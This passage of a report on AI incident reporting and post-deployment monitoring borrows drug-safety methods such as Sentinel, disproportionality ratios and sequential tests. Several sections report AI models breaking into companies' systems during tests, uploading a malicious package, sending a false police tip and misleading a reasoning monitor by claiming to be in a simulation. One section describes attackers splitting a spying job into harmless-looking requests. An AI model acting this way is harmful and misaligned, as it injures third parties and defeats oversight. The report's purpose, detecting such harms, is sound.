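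They then estimated, mainly from figures OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, that about 2.4 million such conversations took place in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. These numbers are probably too high, because OpenAI measured the share of bad answers in especially challenging conversations and the estimate applies it to all conversations about suicide or self-harm. A bad answer is also not the same as an injury. Still, the estimates are so far above the database count that the count is almost no use for judging the scale of the problem. It is also a poor guide to the trend. The estimated number of conversations with a bad answer rose even though their share fell from about 60% to 33%, because the number of conversations in which people sought such help tripled, from 4 million to 12 million.

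Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions that an event must meet before it appears in a public database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. If half of the remaining events met each condition in turn, only 1.6% would appear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 reported incidents involving children, found that sudden events that interest lawyers and journalists are more likely to be reported than harms that are private or build up slowly.

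A specialised database can record more about causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 602 candidate reports about AI agents, systems that act through software tools, and merged duplicates to leave 487 records. Each record distinguishes harm that happened from harm that someone showed to be possible. Only five of the 285 records from research demonstrations or responsible disclosure by security researchers involved actual harm. Without this distinction, an increase in researchers' findings could be mistaken for an increase in accidents.

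The EU and California require certain AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do the same in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged reports specific to AI as of May 2026. None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, so outside researchers cannot count on learning from them.

### A form that people can complete

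The reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues is a good starting point. They link follow-up reports to the first one, let reporters mark dates as known, estimated or unknown, and tell them to describe what the system did without guessing at causes. But the template requires the reporter's name, which will deter some employees and victims, and the model version, which many people cannot find out. It also has a field for the number of people harmed but none for the number exposed.

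With a better form, the reporter would supply what a witness can know, and the developer would add the technical details and the exposure. In the version below, only the first five fields are required, and "unknown" is always an acceptable answer.

| Field | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| **From the reporter** | |
| 1. Event | What the system did and what happened next, in plain words |
| 2. Reporter's role | User, person affected by someone else's use, professional, researcher or employee; name optional |
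| 3. System | Product and route of access: app, API, another company's service or downloaded weights. Software fills in the version where possible |
| 4. Dates | When the event happened and when somebody noticed it, each marked known, estimated or unknown |
| 5. Status | Harm that occurred, a near miss, or a flaw shown only in a test |
| 6. Grounds for suspecting AI | Saw the output, heard from someone else, or inferred it |
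| 7. Use | What the person was trying to do, and whether anyone was misusing the system |
| 8. Outcome | Injury, loss or other effect; number of people affected; whether the harm is over, continuing or permanent |
| 9. Other causes and repeat attempts | For example, "the same answer in 4 of 20 tries" |
| 10. Evidence | Conversation, screenshots or files, with a warning about illegal material |
| 11. Other recipients | Who else has the report, and whether it is already public |
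| **From the developer** | |
| 12. Configuration | Exact version, instructions, safeguards and tools in use at the time |
| 13. Exposure | Number of users or conversations for that version over the same period |
| 14. Finding | Likely cause, confidence, action taken and reasons for closing the case |

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) points out that reports can arrive months after the event, so the form needs the date of the event. With only the report date, an analyst may blame a version that did not exist when the harm occurred. For downloaded weights, field 3 should also include the file name, the site it came from and any known changes, since a derivative model may have caused the problem.

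Field 7 separates the user's aim from the product's purpose. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) found that incident databases often list a misuser's aim as the system's purpose. Cases of misuse also need follow-up questions about the attacker, because security investigators need more of this information than safety investigators do (*Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026).

The warning in field 10 is legally necessary because, as Longpre and colleagues note, possessing sexual images of children or submitting them as evidence may be a crime, even if a model generated them. The form should direct reporters of such images to the proper authority before they upload a file.

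A model version with fewer reports of harm can still have more reports per conversation. Suppose version A has 30 reports from 10 million conversations and version B has 20 from 2 million. Version A then has 3 reports per million conversations, and version B has 10. If users of both versions are equally likely to report harm, version B needs attention first.

### Failures that a better form cannot fix

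Many victims will never look for the reporting form. Someone who sends money after hearing a relative's cloned voice on the telephone may think of the call only as fraud and, like the Finnish professionals who had never noticed a drug reaction, see nothing to report. Police forces, banks and hospitals already hear from such victims, so adding a question about AI to their records would probably find more cases than advertising a new website. For harms that are very common or very private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the services.

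Some people know that a model harmed them but have no way to tell its developer. For example, an agent may send false information to a business that has no account with the company behind it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that companies that deploy agents could be unable to see such effects. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks and related policies of 11 developers. Eight clearly offered rewards for finding flaws, but only six clearly described channels for reporting problems, though the companies may do more than they publish. Members of the public should be able to file a report without an account. With open weights, there may be no accounts at all, and a victim may be able to identify only the site that hosts the files. That site should pass the report to both the original developer and whoever modified the model.

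Opening the channel to everyone will bring in many trivial reports. In Germany, minor reactions made up about three-quarters of drug reaction reports by 2020. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports a day, 20 of them serious, and its staff can read 100. If they choose at random, they will find about two of the serious ones. If software flags 90% of the serious reports and 5% of the others, staff will have 67 to read, including 18 serious ones. They can use the remaining time to check a random sample of the unflagged reports. The developer should keep all the unflagged reports, because many similar minor complaints may point to a larger problem.

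The developer often both receives reports of harm and decides what to conclude from them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish these reports or share them with competitors, so a company could close a complaint as user error without the public knowing it existed. Drug companies have less control, because patients can report directly to the regulator. For AI, an independent body could issue the case number and receive a copy of each report as soon as someone files it. The developer would still investigate, since it holds the logs, and would add its finding to the report. It could not delete the report, and the reporter could dispute the finding.

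Such a body would need to keep its reports secure. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. The body could publish the number and type of reports immediately and withhold technical details until the developer has fixed the flaw. For published weights, where no fix reaches every copy, disclosing the details on a set date would at least give the people running the model a chance to protect themselves.

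## Watching how a hosted model is used

Because most harms go unreported, drug regulators also search for them in records that hospitals and insurers keep for other purposes. The US FDA does this through its Sentinel System, which grew out of a 2007 law and became fully operational in 2016. The operator of a hosted model has comparable records in its logs of what users asked and what the model did.

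### How Sentinel searches records without pooling them

Each insurer or health system in Sentinel keeps its patients' records on its own computers and converts them to a shared format. To find out whether a new blood thinner causes bleeding, a coordinating centre writes one program and sends it to every partner. The partners run it and return mainly totals, such as the number of new users, the days they took the drug and the number who went to hospital with bleeding. The centre combines the totals and rarely needs to see an individual's record.

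The blood thinner dabigatran, which went on sale in 2010, showed why this is useful. The FDA soon received many reports of serious bleeding, far more than for the older drug warfarin. But doctors tend to report reactions to new drugs more readily, and they already knew that warfarin causes bleeding. In 2012 the FDA announced that a pilot version of Sentinel had found no higher rate of bleeding among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin. That analysis adjusted little for differences between the two groups of patients. A 2014 FDA study of more than 134,000 older patients did adjust for them, and found more bleeding in the stomach and gut with dabigatran but fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain.

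Sentinel works best for harms that appear soon after treatment, lead the patient to see a doctor and have a clear diagnostic code. It works poorly for over-the-counter medicines, and for illnesses that take ten years to develop, because many Americans change insurers in that time. The records also contain little information about smoking, diet and other habits that could explain a difference between two groups.

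### From logs to an investigation

Chat logs describe how people use a model in far more detail than an insurer's prescription records describe how patients use a drug. But insurers also record later illnesses, whereas chat logs almost never show what happened afterwards, so an operator mostly has to search for suspicious use and then work out whether it hurt anyone.

Reading a random sample of conversations is a good way to measure common problems. If a model gives flattering but bad advice in 1% of conversations, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. The same sample will usually contain no case of a harm that occurs in one conversation in 100,000.

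An operator can find rare harms by running a classifier, a program that scores every conversation for signs of a particular problem. Some classifiers run while the model is acting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that checks for attempts to escape a testing environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier that runs afterwards can score the whole conversation, but it may be too late to prevent harm.

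Classifiers find only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to look for, but summaries of many conversations can reveal others. Anthropic's tool Clio uses a language model to describe each conversation without personal details, groups similar descriptions, names the groups and discards those with too few users. Analysts then see topics and totals instead of people's messages. In 2024 Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. But Rao and colleagues note that Clio cannot determine what a user intended, and that its developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. A minimum group size that protects individuals can also hide a small group of dangerous users.

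A person then reads the flagged material and decides whether to investigate the account. The investigator looks at the account's other conversations, its payment details and any other accounts that behave similarly. This wider search matters because a capable attacker can divide a job into requests that each look harmless. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude they were testing a client's defences and gave it the work in small pieces. After noticing suspicious activity, Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, closing accounts as it found them.

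Finally, the operator needs evidence from outside the chat. In a 2024 paper on post-deployment monitoring, Merlin Stein and colleagues distinguished data on model use, data on the use of applications built on the model, and data on incidents and other impacts. Suppose a company builds a homework helper on another developer's model. The developer's usage data shows the prompts that arrive through its API. The company's application data shows that one pupil came back 40 times in a week and copied most of the answers. Only the school has the impact data, which is the pupil's result in an exam taken without the helper. Somebody would have to connect all three to find out whether the product harms learning.

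Schools, banks and developers could do this without pooling their records if, as in Sentinel, each ran an agreed query and shared the totals. Linking the records would be harder than in medicine, because an insurer's file already ties the drug to the illness, while a developer and a bank may have no identifier in common. In a fraud, the model's user and the victim are also different people.

### Why most alerts are false

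Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Out of 10 million conversations, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one in 112 flagged conversations is harmful, even though the classifier labels 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

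Some behaviours that developers look for are even rarer. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's monitors found clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002% of the model's outputs. At exactly that rate, the classifier in the example would raise about 557 alerts for every real case.

The review workload grows with the size of the service. At 100 million conversations a day, the classifier in the first example would raise about 100,900 alerts a day. If each alert takes five minutes to read, the operator would need about 1,400 people, each reviewing for six hours a day. Reviewers would read for more than nine hours for each real case they found, and nearly all of that time would go to harmless conversations that may be very personal.

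Catching more of the harmful conversations would barely reduce this workload. Even a classifier that caught all of them would raise 101 alerts for each real case if it still wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead would reduce the number to 12. An operator might do this by running every alert through a second, slower classifier. If the second classifier keeps 90% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones, reviewers receive 2,810 alerts a day, 810 of them real, which about 39 people can read. The system would then miss 190 harmful conversations a day instead of 100.

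The saving depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes. If the first wrongly flags a crime story, the second may well flag it too. If the second classifier passed 20% of the false alerts on to reviewers, the operator would need about 290 reviewers.

Counting alerts by account can also help. Suppose each account has 20 conversations and an investigator looks at any account with three alerts. A harmless account would reach three alerts by chance about once in a million, while an account with five harmful conversations would reach three 99% of the time. These figures assume independent errors, but a novelist who writes about murder will set off the same classifier repeatedly. The rule also misses anyone who needs just one harmful answer or who opens a new account each time.

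In 2026, after finding that its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about, which involved seven runs of a model, and no others as severe. Human reviewers spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 770,000 hours. Using a model as the reviewer makes such a search possible, but the reliability of the result then depends on that model's judgement.

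### Counting harm against use

The same search shows how much a rate depends on its denominator. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had no chance of attacking anyone. Anthropic's earlier search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Six of the seven runs were in that group, a rate of about one in 23,500.

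Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, want public registries of AI failures to also include how much the systems are used, measured by the number of systems in use, hours of work or tool calls (actions in which a model operates other software). An operator of a hosted model has these figures and could publish them with the number of accounts it closes for misuse.

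The unit used to measure failure rates matters most for agents. Suppose that serious failures rise from two to six per million tasks after an update, while the average task grows from 10 tool calls to 100. Failures per million tool calls have fallen from 0.2 to 0.06, but a customer who gives the agent a task faces three times the risk of a serious failure.

### How long detection takes

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. It claimed to have seen someone matching a description near the scene, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions forbade creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

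Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The company therefore took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to notify the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The police had not noticed the tip themselves because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact".

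The tip came from a company test, so it does not measure how fast Anthropic notices harm in customers' conversations. Harm should be easier to find in a test, however, because Anthropic controlled the exercise and could read the transcript without intruding on any customer's privacy. A complete log leads to quick detection only if somebody is searching it for the right kind of event.

One of the break-ins, in January 2026, took longer to find. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic searched for such cases in July but overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. It found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. In the earlier example of a hosted model with a possible flaw, a seven-month delay would raise the expected harm from 10 units to 35.

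Waiting for victims to complain would not have worked well either. CyberScoop reported that two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents Anthropic found had not detected the intrusions before the company contacted them.

Anthropic then tested which of its monitors would have caught the break-ins. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 systems installed it. The model's repeated written claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor. A monitor that also checks outside evidence, such as whether an internet address is real, would be harder to mislead this way.

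### Gaps in methods, visibility and incentives

Anthropic's reports describe one company's difficulties. Rao and colleagues surveyed the wider field in *NIST AI 800-4*, a March 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST. About 200 outside experts and staff from at least ten federal agencies attended its three workshops. The report sorts monitoring into six categories.

| Category | What the operator monitors | A difficulty the report identifies |
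|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers for comparison are often late, costly or unavailable |
| Operations | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Operators know little about who the users are and what they intend |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | A model may behave differently when it is being monitored |
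| Compliance | Whether the system meets laws and rules | Many organisations do not look for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | Incident records can miss a small harm to each of thousands of people |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the 87 papers in the review, while security took up a larger share of the papers. The review suggests that researchers may have neglected how people and AI systems affect each other. If so, nobody yet knows how to measure some of the harms that practitioners worry about.

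Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do after finding something unusual. There are few agreed standards, and a measure that suits one use may mean little for another. Participants also warned that people tend to study whatever is easy to count. An operator can count refusals every hour, for example, but a fall in refusals might mean either that the model has become more helpful or that its safeguards have weakened.

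No one company sees the whole system. A developer may not know what a business customer does with its model, and the customer may not know what the developer has changed in it. Companies see even less when employees use personal accounts for work.

Companies also have weak incentives to monitor use and disclose what they find. Monitoring is expensive, and one participant doubted that companies would build it unless customers were willing to pay. Publishing the results can expose a company to lawsuits and give rivals useful information. A developer that looks hard for incidents and reports them honestly may also seem more dangerous than one that does neither, so the number of incidents companies disclose is a poor way to compare their safety.

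### What the operator cannot see

Better classifiers would not remove every blind spot, because some result from privacy promises to users. Operators could learn more by keeping all conversations indefinitely and reading more of them, but people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. Removing names does not solve this privacy problem, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an agent's actions could be enough to identify its user.

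Some business customers have contracts under which the operator does not retain their data. The operator can still run a classifier as each request passes through and count the alerts. It cannot reread the conversation to check whether an alert was false, or search old traffic for a harm it learns about later. In August, Anthropic could find the January break-in only because it still had the transcripts. A possible compromise is to keep flagged conversations for a short time under the customer's control, so an investigator can ask to see them.

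Slow harms are difficult to detect from single conversations. Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot may have hundreds of conversations, none of them alarming by itself. The signs are changes over time, such as longer sessions late at night and fewer mentions of friends. To see them, the operator must follow the same person for months, which means keeping the kind of intimate history that privacy rules try to limit. The operator still cannot tell from the logs whether the chatbot made the person lonely or the person started using it because they were already lonely. Repeatedly surveying users who agree to take part, and comparing them with people who use the product less, would give better evidence.

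People can also divide their use among several companies' models. An attacker might plan a fraud with one company's model, write the messages with another's and translate them with a model running on a laptop, which leaves no log with any company. Each company sees only a fragment that looks innocent. Companies could share technical traces of accounts they have closed, such as payment details or internet addresses. Sharing conversations is harder, because they may contain personal data that companies cannot legally pass on without consent, and business contracts may also prevent it.

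Outside researchers usually see none of these logs and have to rely on what the operator chooses to publish. One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to a chatbot in return for sharing them. These volunteers are unlikely to represent all users. Rao and colleagues also cite a study of WildChat in which software for detecting personal details mostly missed the sensitive content of sexual stories. Sentinel's method would suit researchers better. They could write a query, the operator could run it on its own logs, and an independent auditor could check the program and the totals before anyone published them.

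## Deciding whether a rise in reports is real

Reports of harm can increase because a model has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because a larger share of its users complain. Drug regulators have spent decades learning to tell these explanations apart. Their usual first step uses only the reports and doesn't require a count of users.

### Comparing one model's reports with the rest

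Disproportionality analysis compares the share of one product's reports that concern a particular harm with the same share for all other products. Suppose a database holds 7,000 reports about AI models, 1,000 of them about model X.

| | Encouragement of self-harm | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | a = 40 | b = 960 | 1,000 |
| All other models | c = 60 | d = 5,940 | 6,000 |

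The proportional reporting ratio is PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]. Self-harm makes up 4% of the reports about X and 1% of the reports about other models, so the PRR is 4. At that 1% share, X would have 10 self-harm reports instead of 40. The reporting odds ratio, ROR = (a/b) / (c/d), uses odds instead of shares and is about 4.1. The two measures are close when the harm makes up a small share of all reports.

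A high PRR based on one or two reports may be due to chance. Under the usual screening rule, which Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed in 2001, a product deserves a closer look if it has at least three reports of the harm, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from those expected if the shares were equal. If they were equal, chi-square would exceed 4 slightly less than 5% of the time. Model X has a chi-square of about 53, and the 95% confidence interval for its PRR runs from 2.7 to 5.9.

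Model X passes easily, but this means only that somebody should investigate. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, stress that such ratios are not estimates of risk, because the table doesn't show how many people used each product. Suppose X handled 40 million conversations and the other models 60 million. The rate of self-harm reports would then be the same for X as for the other models, at one per million conversations. X stands out only because its users complain less about everything else, 24 times per million conversations compared with 99 for the other models. If the developer halved those other complaints, X's PRR would rise to 7.7 even if the number of self-harm reports stayed the same.

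The ratio can also hide a problem. If a news story prompted 240 more self-harm reports about a rival model, self-harm's share of reports about other models would rise from 1% to 4.8%, and X's PRR would fall below 1. Drug analysts call this masking. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation without the product that dominates the reports.

The PRR also depends on which models X is compared with. If X is a companion chatbot and most other models in the database write software, X will have a high PRR for self-harm simply because people rarely discuss their feelings with a coding tool. Comparing X only with other companion chatbots is fairer, but if all of them encourage self-harm, none will stand out. Cancer drugs pose the same problem because so many can damage the heart that a new one that does so may look normal beside the rest. Cutroneo and colleagues advise starting with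 the whole database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

An analyst who checks every model for every type of harm will also raise some false alarms. With 50 models and 40 types of harm, there are 2,000 combinations to check. Even if no model differed from the others, about 50 of these combinations would have a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1.

Despite these weaknesses, the method can detect problems sooner. *Early signal detection of adverse events following influenza vaccination* calculated the PRR week by week from past reports in the Australian state of Victoria. The PRR would have flagged two known problems with influenza vaccines 15 and 11 days before the real alerts, and it crossed the threshold in only two other weeks. However, the researchers already knew which problems to look for, and unknown harms are harder to detect.

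### Checking every week without multiplying false alarms

A developer that knows how much people use a model can compare the number of reports with the number it expects. It will want to do this every week, but each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. If each of 52 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Checks on a running total overlap, so the chance rises less, but 50 of them still raise it from 5% to about 32%.

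The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccination and medical records at several health organisations, ran into this problem when it began weekly checks. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that the team first used a sequential test for which they had to choose in advance the size of increase to look for. If a vaccine raised a risk by 20%, they could find a problem when testing for a 20% increase but find none when testing for a doubling. Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, solved this by estimating the size of the increase from the data. Kulldorff and colleagues published the method in 2011 as the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT.

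Let μ be the number of reports the developer expects if nothing has changed, and c the number it has received. The test assumes that reports arrive independently, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the true rate is R times the expected one, the observed count is e^((1−R)μ) × R^c times as likely as it would be with no increase. This expression is largest when R = c/μ. Substituting that value and taking the logarithm gives the log likelihood ratio:

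LLR = (μ − c) + c ln(c/μ)

The formula applies when c is greater than μ; otherwise the LLR is zero. With 10 reports expected and 20 received, the LLR is −10 + 20 × ln 2, or about 3.86. Receiving 20 reports is therefore about 48 times as likely if the rate has doubled as if it hasn't changed.

Whether 3.86 is enough depends on how long the developer planned to keep checking. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives thresholds that keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole monitoring period. The threshold is 3.63 if monitoring will end at 20 expected reports, 3.82 at 50 and 3.91 at 80. The 20 reports received are therefore a signal under either of the shorter plans but not under the longest, which has a higher threshold because more checking creates more chances for a false alarm. The developer has to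 choose the plan before it sees the data.

Checking repeatedly means that more reports are needed before the test signals. When 10 reports are expected, a one-off test would signal at 16 received, whereas the sequential test with a limit of 50 needs 20. But with the sequential test, the developer does not have to wait for a fixed date. If it expects two reports a week and the true rate has doubled, this test will almost certainly signal, on average after about four and a half weeks. If the rate has risen by half, the test has an 80% chance of signalling, and takes about ten weeks on average when it does.

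A standard MaxSPRT can signal after a single early report. Kulldorff and Silva also found that requiring at least three reports improves the test, because it removes some early false alarms and so allows lower thresholds later. For a doubled risk and a limit of 20 expected events, this change raised the chance of detection from 92.1% to 93.6% and shortened the average wait. They suggest a minimum of three to six reports.

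All of this assumes that μ is right. If use of the model has grown by 40%, the developer should have expected 14 reports instead of 10, and the same 20 reports give an LLR of only 1.13, far below any of the thresholds. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* deals with a related weakness. Sequential tests assume that data already tested will not change, but late reports, merged duplicates and corrected version numbers all change it.

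### Other reasons for a rise

The extra reports that follow news coverage may describe old events or concern similar products. When the manufacturer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin over severe muscle damage, reports of such damage increased for other drugs of the same type. Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent studies have found publicity less important than people once thought, so a developer should not dismiss a rise just because it followed news coverage. The developer can sort the reports by the date of the event. If many describe conversations that took place before the story, better awareness explains at least part of the rise. If events become more frequent from the day of an update, the update is a more likely cause.

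Drug analysts also expect the Weber effect, in which reports peak about two years after a product's approval and then decline, though the evidence for it is weak. Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds* describes a study of 62 drugs launched between 2006 and 2010 that did not find the effect. *Diverging Safety Signals* found it for only one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy. AI models often have successors within months, so any early peak would have to be much shorter. A developer can allow for such a peak by comparing each version with its predecessor at the same number of weeks after launch.

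Changes in user numbers are easier to account for with a hosted model, because the operator can count conversations. Researchers who lack such a count use substitutes. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* used the amount of each drug its manufacturer shipped. Download counts could be a substitute for open weights, but they are less reliable because one download may serve a million people or nobody. Even an exact count of users does not reveal a change in how readily people or companies pass on reports. Such a change was the main reason for the German increase that Dubrall and colleagues studied.

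Negative controls, which are outcomes the product cannot have caused, can help to detect such a change. A sequential test does not correct for biased data, so *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* combines MaxSPRT with a correction for bias, estimated from negative controls. For a chatbot, complaints about billing could serve as a rough control for a new model version. If they rise by 40% in the same weeks as reports of self-harm, there are probably more users, or users have become more inclined to complain. But billing complaints would not reveal the effect of a news story specifically about self-harm.

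Duplicates can turn one event into an apparent cluster. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, began with 21.6 million records from the FDA's database and removed 3.4 million as repeat versions of cases already included. Some repeats have different case numbers, which makes them harder to recognise. Hundreds of people may see the same chatbot screenshot, and several may report it. If 25 of the 40 self-harm reports about model X were duplicates of reports among the other 15, removing them would lower its PRR from 4 to about 1.5, below the screening threshold.

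The hardest distortion arises when people who are already at risk prefer a particular product. Diabetes itself makes inflammation of the pancreas more likely, so a diabetes drug can appear to cause it. A companion chatbot may similarly attract people who are lonely or depressed. Suppose a harmful outcome affects 10 in 100,000 vulnerable users and 1 in 100,000 others, whichever chatbot they use. If 20% of one chatbot's users are vulnerable and 5% of another's are, the overall rates are 2.8 and 1.45 per 100,000. The first chatbot looks almost twice as dangerous, although the two are equally safe. Comparing the chatbots' rates among vulnerable users alone would remove the difference, but the operator would need to know who those users are, and many would not want it to collect such sensitive information.

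Early users may also differ from later ones. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) cites the shingles vaccine Shingrix, for which early monitoring suggested a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The increase did not last as monitoring continued, and the review suggests that people at higher risk may get a new vaccine first. A signal that fades can still be partly right, and in 2021 the FDA added a warning about the syndrome to the vaccine's label.

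### How often drug signals hold up

The FDA publishes a list of potential safety signals from its database of drug reports. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed the 603 signals the FDA listed from 2008 to 2019. By the end of 2021 the agency had resolved 413, and 78% of those had led to regulatory action, nearly always a change to the drug's label. FDA staff had already selected these signals from a much larger number of statistical alerts, so an automatic alert from a PRR calculation is much less likely to lead to regulatory action.

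Regulatory action also does not prove that the drug caused the harm. For signals from 2014 and 2015, the researchers searched for independent evidence. They found relevant published studies for 57 resolved signals, and at least one study supported the FDA's decision for only 17 of them. The FDA's Sentinel System had relevant assessments for just four signals, none of which corroborated the agency's action. The other signals may still be real, because about 70% of the publications were reports of individual cases or small series, which can seldom settle whether a drug is responsible. The FDA may also have had evidence that it did not publish, so for many signals nobody outside the agency can tell whether it was right.

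Vaccine monitoring provides clearer examples. In 2005 several people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after receiving a new meningitis vaccine, Menactra. The Vaccine Safety Datalink was already monitoring for the condition and found no increase among vaccinated people, so vaccination continued while researchers planned a larger study. The same system detected more seizures after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Further analyses confirmed that children who received it had about twice the seizure risk of those who received two separate injections (relative risk 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), and the official recommendation changed. In both cases investigators had a good comparison group and a short, well-defined period in which the harm would appear. Of the 18 vaccine studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed, 12 stopped at detecting signals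 and did not go on to a second analysis.

### Comparing model versions directly

The developer of a hosted model can randomly assign users to an old or a new version, an experiment that a drug regulator can rarely run. This spreads vulnerable users, news readers and habitual complainers about equally between the two groups, so a large difference in harm must come from the version. The developer should assign whole accounts rather than individual conversations, because one person's conversations are not independent of each other.

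Suppose the old version gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and the new version in 2 of every 100,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer needs about 2.4 million conversations with each version. A service with 100 million conversations a day would reach both totals in just over an hour. But users in the experiment would receive about 70 dangerous answers, about 24 more than if they had all used the old version.

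Randomly assigning users to different versions of a model is easiest to defend ethically when the developer does not know which version is safer, the possible harm is minor and reversible, and users have agreed to take part in tests. It becomes indefensible once there is good reason to think that one version encourages suicide, because the developer would be exposing people to a suspected danger to measure it. Children and people in crisis should not be in such an experiment at all. For milder harms, a sequential test with a limit set in advance lets the developer stop the experiment as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

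Replaying saved prompts tests a model without exposing anyone to it. OpenAI developed its version of the technique to predict a model's behaviour before release. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has a new model write another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tested the method on four GPT-5-series models with about 1.3 million conversations, and for GPT-5.4 it fixed its predictions before looking at real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, where the rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts and the 50% expected from chance.

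Replay predicted exact rates less well. AlgeriaTech reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, with some near a factor of 10, and says the method cannot reliably find behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages. Tasks that use outside tools are also hard to replay, because a website or database may no longer respond as it did. Outside researchers can try a weaker version of replay with public data. OpenAI tested this on five of its models with about 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, but warned that older public conversations may not trigger the failures that occur in current private use.

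A developer can find out whether a rise in reports comes from the model or from its users by replaying prompts from before and after an update on both versions of the model. If both versions fail 10 times per million on the earlier prompts and 20 times per million on the later ones, users have begun to ask for different things. If the old version fails 10 times per million on both sets of prompts and the new version fails 20 times per million on both, the update caused the rise. Conversations from after the update already contain some of the new version's answers, so the fairest comparison uses only the first message of each conversation.

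The developer can also try to reproduce a reported failure by running the same prompt hundreds of times. Success is strong evidence that the failure is real, but being unable to reproduce a problem does not rule it out, as two episodes at Anthropic show. In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. The cause was three faults in the systems that ran the models, each with different symptoms on different hardware. One affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to InfoQ (2025). Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company also said that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed (quoted in Willison, 2025).

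Users of the programming tool Claude Code similarly complained of declining quality in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes made between early March and mid-April. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first the company could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. One bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments hid this bug from the engineers, who took more than a week to find its cause.

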